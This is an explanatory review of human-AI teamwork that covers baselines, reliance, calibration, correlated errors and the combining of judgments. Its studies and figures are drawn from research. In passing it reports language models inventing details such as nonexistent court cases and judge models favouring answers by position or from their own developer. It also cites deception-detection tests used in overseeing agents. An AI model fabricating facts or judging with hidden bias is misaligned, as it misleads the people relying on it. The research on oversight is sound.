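# Human-AI teams in organisations: speed, errors, decision processes and joint performance

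## What counts as a human-AI team, and how is its performance judged?

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that contribute to the same decision or piece of work. A doctor who consults a diagnostic model before naming a disease belongs to such a team. So does an engineer who approves code written by an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as editing files or running programs. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1960, when Joseph Licklider described a "man-computer symbiosis" in which computers would strengthen human thinking as well as automate tasks.

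Some organisations set up human-AI teams to reduce errors, some to handle more cases with the same staff, and some because they own a capable AI but are not allowed to let it decide alone. Whether the team performs well depends a good deal on what it is compared with and on who makes the final decision.

### Who decides last

| Arrangement | Workplace example | Who decides last |
|---|---|---|
| AI as adviser | A dermatologist looks at a model's classification of a skin lesion, then makes the diagnosis | The dermatologist |
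| AI as second reader | A radiologist records a reading of a scan; only then does the software show its own, and the radiologist may revise | The radiologist |
| AI sorting cases for people | An insurer's model pays simple claims at once and passes the others to claims handlers | The AI on the claims it keeps, a handler on the rest |
| Person approving AI output | A clerk in a benefits office reads a ruling that an AI drafted, and signs it or sends it back | The clerk |
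| Person supervising an acting agent | An agent restarts servers and reroutes traffic while an engineer watches and can stop it | The AI on each action, unless the engineer steps in |
| Shared work on one product | A press officer and a language model write a report by turns, each revising the other's text | Whoever releases the report, normally the press officer |

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) distinguishes twenty grades of authority, ten with a person as decision-maker and ten with an AI. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) distinguishes three: the AI advises, the two decide jointly, or the AI decides under human supervision. Its example of a joint decision is stock selection, where the person and the AI both suggest prices. Neither makes the final decision, because a rule written beforehand determines the outcome based on how far they agree.

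The adviser and the second reader differ only in whether the person sees the AI's output before or after making a decision. When a radiologist has to commit to a reading first, the hospital has a record of her unaided decision and can later check whether the AI changed her mind for better or worse. An adviser leaves no such record. Sorting also has a milder form, in which the model only arranges the queue. A person then decides every case, but the model determines how long each one waits, which matters for a patient with a bleed in the brain.

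A person who formally makes the final decision may have little real influence over it, as when a clerk signs every draft unread. Turchi and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a system preserves people's autonomy or turns them into rubber-stampers.

Most of the evidence concerns AI that advises a person. In more than 95% of the systems reviewed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a person made the final decision after input from the AI. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found the same sequence in 13 of 15 trials, but the sample was small and hand-picked, and trial records often leave the sequence and the degree of human oversight unclear. Advice is also the most common role for AI in safety-critical industries, according to *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction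 in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), though nearly all the users it covered were health workers. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (2024) describes people supervising AI agents as an emerging pattern. Results about AI advisers may therefore not apply to agents.

### Two baselines, two verdicts

Let H stand for the performance of the person alone, AI for that of the system alone and HAI for that of the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues define two kinds of success:

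- augmentation: HAI > H
- synergy: HAI > max(H, AI)

A human-AI team achieves augmentation if it outperforms the person alone, and synergy if it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Computer scientists often call synergy complementarity, and their wording can be misleading. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that outperform "either humans alone or AI systems alone". This must mean both, because a team that outperforms only the people has achieved augmentation but not synergy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term impairment for cases in which AI assistance makes people perform worse.

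Whether a human-AI team appears to perform well can depend on whether it is compared with people alone or with the AI alone. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked online workers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from invented ones. Each participant judged 30 reviews. The researchers simulated an AI and set it to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, 2 of 5 very short ones and 1 of 5 with many exclamation marks. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73% (22 of 30), although the researchers told participants it was 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues report that, on this task, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%.

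Over 100 reviews in this experiment, the team gets 14 more answers right than people working alone and 4 fewer than the AI working alone. A firm that employs reviewers would see this as a reason to buy the software, but a firm that already runs the software would see no reason to hire reviewers.

Cabrera and colleagues gave one group only the AI's answers, and gave another group the answers plus short notes on how accurate the AI was for the two kinds of review where it was weak. Only the group with notes did significantly better than people alone, by 6 to 22 points (95% confidence interval). The midpoint of that range is the 14 points above, so the 69% most likely belongs to advice with notes. Neither group matched the AI's own accuracy. The researchers chose the 73%, so it doesn't show what real software could do in 2023 or can do now.

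Vaccaro and colleagues report other experiments that come out differently:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Against the person | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird species in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
| Summaries of posts, marks out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

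The bird task comes from the same study as the hotel reviews, with the same simulated accuracy. In the summary task, a person edited a first version written by an AI, and the result was worse than what people wrote unaided. The two verdicts agree in the last two rows because the person is the stronger partner, so beating the person is the same as beating the better of the two. The baselines differ only where the AI is stronger, which becomes more common as AI improves.

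Many organisations never compare the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate their existing systems. A randomised test of all three set-ups would show them how their current one compares.

### Reading an effect size

Percentage points work for one experiment but not for pooling many, because studies measure performance differently, for example in correct diagnoses, minutes or marks out of seven. Researchers therefore convert each result into Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary around their average.

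Suppose 20 clerks who work alone get 60 files out of 100 right on average, and 20 others who work with an AI get 66. The standard deviation in each group is 12 files. The raw standardised difference is

d = (66 − 60) / 12 = 0.50

Small samples make this figure slightly too high. Multiplying it by about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people, corrects for this. For 40 clerks the correction is 0.98 and g is 0.49. For 10 clerks it would be 0.90, and g would be 0.45. Suppose the AI alone gets 70 files right. With the same standard deviation, the standardised difference between the team and the AI is (66 − 70)/12, or −0.33, so the team again does better than the clerks alone but worse than the AI alone.

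By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Where a lower score is better, as with errors or completion times, researchers reverse the sign so that a positive g always favours the team. The value of g depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on the size of the gain. If the clerks had differed twice as much, the same six extra files would have given a g of only about 0.25, though the office would have gained just as much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) also caution that equal values of g for speed and accuracy need not be equally valuable. Their paper, *AutoAnalysis*, is an automated pooling of experiments with generative AI. It reports a g of 0.53 for teams compared with people alone, and −0.35 compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second figure rests on far fewer comparisons, 171 against 1,955, because most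 experimenters did not measure the AI alone.

### Following advice, case by case

Researchers can't tell from an average how a team arrived at it, so they go through individual cases and record whether the AI was right and whether the person followed its advice.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

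Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting correct output. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, participants correctly overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, leaving the error uncorrected in about six trials out of ten.

The table also accounts for the 4 points lost on the hotel reviews. Each review has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. The AI is right on 73 of 100 reviews. If people reject x of those right answers and correct y of the 27 wrong ones, the team scores 73 − x + y, so a score of 69 means that x exceeds y by 4. People might have rejected 10 right answers and corrected 6 wrong ones, or rejected 20 and corrected 16. The average score can be the same whether people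 rarely overrule the AI or overrule it often and badly, but the two problems would need different remedies.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of the subject, points out that this two-by-two view ignores what the person thought beforehand. If a clerk had the right answer but dropped it and signed a wrong ruling on the AI's advice, the AI did harm. If she would have made the same mistake unaided, the AI changed nothing, yet the table counts both cases as over-reliance. (The definition above counts the second case only if a check would have caught the error.) When the advice is right, the table also doesn't distinguish a clerk who already agreed with it from one whom the AI corrected.

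Schemmer and colleagues, whose measures the review describes, therefore look only at cases where either the person's first decision or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance measures how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Both measures require a decision made before the person sees the advice. 20 of the 22 studies collected one, so in effect they tested the AI as a second reader. An office that uses AI as an adviser cannot calculate either figure from its files unless staff record their own decisions before seeing the advice, at least for a sample of cases.

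### When AI alone is the wrong yardstick

Synergy is the stricter test. If the AI does better by itself, an organisation might as well use it that way, provided it is free to do so. But some laws require human oversight, some errors are too dangerous to leave to a machine, and in medicine or the courts somebody has to answer for the result. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that the early work on complementarity excluded full automation because the person keeps accountability for the final decision. It is a little odd to exclude full automation and then measure every team against it. Where the AI cannot be used alone, the choice is between people with the AI and people without it, so augmentation is the right test. The AI's own score is still useful as a secondary measure. In the hotel example, it would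 show that human control lowers accuracy by 4 points, which a better way of combining the two might recover.

Some errors also matter more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology and bail decisions, a rare mistake can do far more harm than a common one, so including a person may be worthwhile if it prevents a few disasters, even if it makes average performance worse. Suppose an AI alone makes 30 errors on 1,000 scans, 6 of them missed tumours, while a team makes 40, 2 of them missed tumours, and all the other errors are false alarms. The AI is more accurate, but if a missed tumour counts as 50 false alarms, its weighted total is 324 against the team's 138. The weight of 50 is invented, and someone in the hospital would have to justify it, but counting all errors equally is also a choice of weight, in this case 1.

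A team's performance can be judged partly by the time and money it saves or uses. Ferrario and colleagues object that complementarity is a yes-or-no property, which leaves out both the size of the gain and the time and money needed to achieve it. A team that beats both partners by one point but takes ten more minutes of a specialist's time per case is complementary, yet it may not be worth using. A complementary team can also perform badly: if a person is right 30% of the time and an AI 35%, a team that is right 40% of the time still counts as having synergy.

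A team can improve on average and still be unfair, because its errors may fall more heavily on one group of claimants or patients. Ferrario and colleagues observe that a score for the whole dataset can hide such failures, which is a reason to calculate all three scores separately for each group.

An accuracy score does not measure whether people can contest a decision. A claimant who loses a benefit needs somebody who can give reasons, look at the file again and reverse the ruling, and an AI does not meet that need just by being right more often than the clerk. Turchi and colleagues therefore ask that systems support decisions which people can defend and trace, with a record of who contributed what.

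Whichever baseline an organisation picks, it needs cases with known answers. Cabrera and colleagues knew which hotel reviews were fake. A benefits office may have known answers only for the rulings that claimants appealed, which are few and not typical, and it learns those outcomes months later. The scores in this section therefore measure how a team did on past cases, and a clerk cannot tell from them whether to trust the draft on her desk today.

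## How do people and AI systems differ in how they decide and where they go wrong?

Whether the clerk can trust that draft depends partly on how the model produced it. A person and an AI may get the same share of cases right but use different evidence and fail on different cases. An organisation that combines them needs to know what evidence each uses and where each fails, because they can correct each other only on cases where they don't make the same mistake.

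### What each has to go on

A doctor at the bedside sees that the patient is grey and short of breath, and hears from his daughter that he stopped taking his tablets last week. A model that works from the hospital record has these facts only if somebody typed them in, but it can process ten years of blood results that the doctor has no time to read. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, uses an earlier distinction between digital data, which an AI can use, and knowledge from experience, which only people have. As organisations record more, more information becomes available to AI systems. For example, a transcript of the consultation would include the daughter's remark.

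A person can also get missing information. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line. Before rating how urgent a call is, the nurses ask questions, weigh the replies and match them to signs of known conditions, and they can consult a colleague. A model that scores an existing record usually returns a score even if the record is incomplete.

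Chatbots and agents can ask people for input if their designers build in that step, but they may seldom do so. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a procedure in which a model split each task into parts, suggested answers where its confidence was high and left the rest to a person. On one large set of factual questions, the model filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none open. People mostly reviewed the model's answers, although the procedure was meant to have them supply what it lacked.

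### The same case twice

Two experts who see the same file often disagree by more than their managers expect. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes an audit of an insurance company in which underwriters' prices for identical policies differed by a median of 55%, and claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims by 43%. Senior executives in various industries had guessed 10%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* reports a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

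People are also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants answered the same everyday reasoning problems twice, and the correlation between their accuracy on the two attempts was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

Such drift is usually attributed to fatigue, but the evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. A well-known study found that judges granted parole more often in the morning or after a food break, and others found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in the day. Critics replied that the parole effect was probably overestimated, and most researchers in this field looked for patterns without defining in advance what would count as one. Andersson and colleagues did define this in advance. They compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just started the afternoon shift, at the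 same hour and with calls assigned more or less at random. They also compared calls before and after breaks. Tired nurses didn't fall back on their habitual rating more often or rate calls as more urgent. The data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. Fatigue could still have a smaller effect, or an effect in other kinds of work.

A language model doesn't tire, but it can give different answers to the same question because most chatbots choose each word partly at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, both now old, judge which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on the same question. The rate was only 4% to 6% for the median question but above 20% for eight of the 29. This was a hard test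 because Yagubyan had picked answers of nearly equal quality. Turning the randomness off made the verdicts more consistent, but some still varied.

Models' verdicts also change with details that should be irrelevant. One of the two models, GPT-4o-mini, favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 questions, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. *JudgeSense* (2026) likewise found that rewording the request changes verdicts more than a model's random variation does, especially when the request is for a rating. Newer or larger models tend to be more consistent. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), informal wording in the text under review flipped about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts, while noise of a single kind flipped only about 2% of a GPT model's.

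A good current model is probably more consistent than a group of experts, though none of these studies gave both the same test. Its consistency also depends on its instructions, so two departments that run the same model with differently worded prompts may treat identical claims differently, much as two underwriters do.

### Confidence and reasons

A confidence figure helps the clerk if it is higher on correct drafts than on wrong ones. A model that attaches "80% sure" to every draft and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't help the clerk find the 20% that are wrong.

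When models put their confidence into words, it matches their accuracy poorly and is a weak guide to which answers are right. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which stated confidence clustered between 80% and 100% regardless of accuracy. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 models with people on 13 kinds of psychological task and found that the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than people's did. The probabilities that the models computed for their possible answers did about as well as people's confidence, so part of the problem lies in how models express confidence, not in the underlying computation. Stated confidence still carries some information. In the data of Shi and colleagues, a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of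 the time for Anthropic's Sonnet and 68% for Google's Gemini, compared with 50% by chance.

Some organisations run a model several times and trust an answer it repeats. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined this practice using 265,000 model answers collected by students, 50 for each case. In 77% of cases involving graduate-level science questions with four options, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. A smaller version was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Reasoning in steps cut the error rate among the smaller model's repeated answers from 39% to 28%. These models date from 2025, but an exploratory check on later Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence. Consistency makes a model easier to audit but does not guarantee that its answers are right.

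Stated reasons are harder to check than confidence. One way to test them, in both people and models, is to change something that should make no difference and see whether the answer changes. If GPT-4o-mini prefers an answer because it came first, an explanation that mentions only the answer's quality is at best incomplete. When Yagubyan had the models score each answer separately, the average gap was under 0.4 points out of 10, yet the same models regularly picked a winner when they had to compare. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, reframing the same problem sometimes changed the answers of both the participants and the models. Two judges whose sentences differ by three and a half years will each give reasons drawn from the case, so a written rationale is weak evidence of what produced the ruling.

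### Where the errors fall

A clerk who misreads a rule on one file may well read it correctly on the next. A model that misapplies a rule because of its training or prompt will tend to repeat the mistake on every file with the feature that triggered it, so its mistakes are easier to predict once somebody has found that feature.

It is difficult to predict where AI will go wrong because its ability is uneven across tasks that look alike to people. Researchers call this ability "jagged", a word that an experiment with management consultants made popular. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) notes that leading systems answer expert-level science questions and write working code, but struggle to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. A clerk who has seen a model handle a difficult appeal will naturally assume that it can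 count the children in a photograph.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to online participants without special training. The figures for people are based on the majority answer of several participants.

| Task | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
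| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Simple factual questions (SimpleQA) | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Spotting deception (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Spotting deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Spotting deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |

The AI's lead over people ranges from 32 points to slightly below zero, and it varies considerably even among the three deception-detection tests. Lists of what AI can't do also go out of date quickly. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 set of questions that were simple for people, who scored 92%, while GPT-4 with added tools scored 15%. Later systems closed much of that gap. An organisation learns more from testing a model on the organisation's own files than from results or lists like these.

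Models can also invent details, such as a court case that never happened. The invented case has a name, a year and a court like any real one, so readers can't tell from the style that it is false. One explanation, reported by Margondai and colleagues, is that common training and testing practices reward guessing over admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns nothing.

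AI can still make fewer errors than people overall. GPT-5-mini beat the participants on eight of nine tasks, and across the eight tasks in the researchers' main comparison it was right 68.9% of the time, against 49.9% for the participants. Those participants were laypeople, but AI has also overtaken experts on graduate-level science questions. In 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% and the best model 39%; by December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.7%. Margondai and colleagues are more doubtful about a trial in which an AI correctly diagnosed at least 80% of difficult published cases and doctors 20%, because the AI's developer ran the trial and the doctors could not look anything up.

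### When two judges are wrong together

Error correlation is how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. Take two judges who decide yes-or-no cases and are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If their errors coincide, both are wrong on 20%. For anything in between, statisticians use the coefficient φ (phi), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that coincide:

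P(both wrong) = 0.04 + 0.16 × φ

The variance of each judge's errors is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose the first judge drafts 100 rulings, 20 of them wrong, and the second decides every case from scratch and flags each disagreement.

| φ | Both wrong | Wrong drafts that the second judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 16.0 of 20 |
| 0.41 | 10.6% | 9.4 of 20 |
| 0.60 | 13.6% | 6.4 of 20 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0 of 20 |

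The two middle values come from Shi and colleagues, who measured a φ of 0.41 between people and an AI model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. In their study, 416 online raters answered 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The raters' most common answer was right on 62.5% of questions, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7%. That share is probably higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers left out tasks on which models already scored 70% or more. Xu and colleagues found a share of 8.9% in a study where the AI was further ahead of the people.

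Experts and AI models can make nearly independent errors. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the judgments of a pair of specially trained models with those of the majority of 48 experts on 89 pitches in management. Both were right on 24, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 19. The sample is small, and results differ on other tasks. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that in 15 of 22 combinations of problem and format, the answers of one model, Gemma, tracked individual participants' answers about as closely as other people's answers did. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can be expected to share some errors with people.

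Errors overlap even more between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

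Random picking understates how often independent judges would choose the same wrong answer, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Margondai and colleagues also cite an estimate that 6.5% of the answer keys are wrong in MMLU, the collection from which both sets of questions came. When two good models give the right answer to such a question, both are marked wrong. These errors could explain some of the similarity between accurate models, but hardly all of it.

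The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but later work finds the same. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measured overlap as the number of documents that two models both misclassify, divided by the number that at least one of them misclassifies. On one task the average overlap was 0.63, compared with the 0.11 expected from two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time.

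### One model at every desk

Suppose an office handles 300 claims a year that depend on one awkward rule, and each clerk has a 10% chance of misreading it. With 50 clerks, about five misread it and about 30 claimants get a wrong ruling. If one model with the same 10% chance handles all the claims, the expected number of wrong rulings is still 30, but the actual number is either 0 or 300. People also tend to notice the clerks' mistakes because colleagues treat similar claims differently, and a single model produces no such disagreement. The model's mistake is easier to fix once discovered, because the office can correct one prompt and rerun the 300 claims instead of finding and retraining each of the five clerks.

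Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. With one shared model it would be 75%, since every firm would interview the same people. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable. A shared model also had a benefit when each firm had a single post to fill. Applicants who found a job got one nearer the top of their own list, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

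A common remedy is to have a second AI check the first. Kim and colleagues show that when one model marks another's answers, it accepts a wrong answer if its own answer contains the same mistake. It therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. Adding more models helps less than expected. In the Colombian study, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

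*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models, measured by their errors, gave about as much information as two independent votes, because those errors were correlated. If every pair among k judges has error correlation ρ, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With 32 judges and a ρ of 0.46, that comes to 2.1, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or 2.2.

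Using a second model is still better than relying on one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Song had to discard some records of doubtful origin. The mixed pair also did not clearly beat two reviews by the outside model, which was the stronger of the two, so the gain may come more from that model's ability than from combining different models. Li and colleagues offer firmer support for choosing models that differ. They replaced at most two members of a small panel, usually removing strong models that duplicated each other, and this made the panel's errors more varied and its majority vote slightly more accurate.

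People don't make independent errors either. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Their simulated majority votes were right 70.5% of the time, compared with the 75.6% expected if their errors had been independent. Participants who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors with one another, but they may have shared more with the AI, which would make them less useful for checking its answers. Shi and colleagues found that on questions Sonnet got wrong, raters working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who first saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time. They did not design the study to test cause and effect, but accuracy was also lower with a second method of assistance, which used Gemini (21.8%, compared with 36.2% for raters working alone).

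## When can a person and an AI together be more accurate than either alone?

A human-AI team can gain accuracy only on cases where one member is right, the other is wrong, and the team can tell which one is right. If both are right, there is nothing to improve, and if both give the same wrong answer, no disagreement alerts the team to the error.

On 28.2% of the questions in Shi and colleagues' study, either the raters' most common answer or Sonnet's was right, but not both. A team that always chose the right answer in these cases would score 78% overall. A team that chose by coin toss would score 63.9%, slightly less than Sonnet alone. To beat Sonnet, a team would have to choose correctly in more than 55% of these cases.

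Augmentation doesn't require this skill. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve by always following it.

### Telling who is right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give formal conditions for a team to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. For each case, they record whether the person's own judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision were right. They assume that the team never rejects an answer on which the person and the AI agree. The team is then more accurate than the AI if the cases where it sides with a correct person against a wrong AI outnumber those where it sides with a wrong person against a correct AI. It is more accurate than the person if the cases where it sides with a correct AI against a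 wrong person outnumber those where it sides with a wrong AI against a correct person. To be more accurate than either alone, the team must meet both conditions.

A person and an AI need some information about the case at hand, beyond their overall accuracy, to do better together than either does alone. If a clerk knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time and she is right 75% of the time, she has no reason to treat one disagreement differently from another. She will side with the AI in all of them and score 80%, the same as the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a rule which uses only the two accuracies generally cannot produce synergy.

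One source of joint gains is confidence that helps separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) paired people with several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence did this. For each 10-point rise in the chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, the team's accuracy relative to its better member rose by about 2 points. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* likewise names calibration as a first requirement for a team that includes a stronger AI. Xu and colleagues found that combining people and the AI beat either alone on a low-confidence subset of their questions, where the two were about equally accurate. All three methods of combining them raised the odds of a right answer to between 2.6 and 2.8 times the odds for either alone.

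When the AI is much more accurate than the person, it can be harder for the two together to outperform the AI alone. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger AI less often, which prevents this joint gain. They also report that the gain is still possible despite automation bias, the tendency to use an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing evidence, provided the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases.

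The rule that gains come only from disagreements has one exception. Partners who share how strong their evidence is, not only their verdicts, can be right together where each alone would be wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the sick and raise a false alarm for 1% of the healthy. If one flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, so neither would start treatment on that flag alone. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%.

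### How far apart the two can be

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied how a gap in accuracy and correlated errors limit the gain from combining human and AI answers. They had 145 participants sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and knife, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same 4,800 pictures. The researchers then statistically combined the answers of a person and a network, two people, or two networks. No participant saw a network's answer, so the study measured how accurate combined answers can be and did not test how people would use a network's answers as advice.

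This test is stricter than synergy because a mixed pair has to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, and two people already do better than one. It is useful for a manager who has one clerk and can add either a second clerk or an AI.

Pairs made up of a person and a network had an advantage because the two judged more independently. The correlation between their underlying scores was around 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. A network that was less accurate than a person could therefore be a better second judge than another person. Similarly, adding a person to a more accurate network could improve accuracy more than adding a second network.

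But mixed pairs beat pairs of people and pairs of networks only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. For their comparison with theory, Steyvers and colleagues set the correlation between partners' scores at 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of people and 0.71 for pairs of networks. If we apply their formula to a choice between two options and assume that both partners' scores are equally noisy, a person who is right 75% of the time needs a network that is right between about 70% and 83% of the time. If the person's and network's scores were uncorrelated, that range would widen to between about 63% and 95%, but a very large gap in accuracy would still keep the mixed pair from doing better.

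The experiment also measured how much it helps to be able to tell which partner is right. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the method used both partners' confidence and corrected for the mistakes that each typically made. Without any of this information, they were right 63.6% of the time. Leaving out only the network's confidence lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and leaving out only the person's lowered it by 1.0. The difference is partly because the networks gave a probability for all 16 categories, while the people gave one rating. These networks are long out of date, but the limits from accuracy gaps and correlation apply to any pair of judges.

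### Evidence counted twice

A computer weighed the two answers in that study, but in most offices a person does this and may do it badly. Suppose a clerk doubts a claim because a payslip is missing, and the AI recommends rejection for the same reason. If she treats the recommendation as a second, independent reason, she counts the missing payslip twice. Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

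Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, modelled such a clerk mathematically. She has to choose between two answers that are equally likely before she considers any evidence. She and the AI each have some pieces of evidence, and they may have some in common. The information overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has.

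The model represents evidence as log odds. Odds of 3 to 1 for an answer become 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, and odds of 3 to 1 against it become −1.1. Independent pieces of evidence can be combined by adding their log odds.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ℓ_H, ℓ_A | The person's and the AI's evidence on a case, in log odds; the sign shows which answer it favours |
| τ_H, τ_A | Capability: how informative each one's evidence is on average |
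| λ | Information overlap, from 0 (all the AI's evidence is new to the person) to 1 (none of it is) |
| α | Awareness of the overlap, from 0 (the person ignores it) to 1 (she allows for all of it) |
| β | Trust: 1 means that she discounts nothing, 0.25 that she gives the AI's evidence a quarter of the weight she otherwise would |
| w_H, w_A | The weights that she ends up giving to her own and the AI's evidence |
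| r | Signal-to-noise ratio of her combined evidence |
| Φ | The standard normal distribution function: the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below a given value |

The person adds up the weighted evidence and picks the answer that the sign of the total favours:

total = w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A

Her weights depend on how she sees the overlap and how far she trusts the AI:

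w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

The accuracy of the team is then

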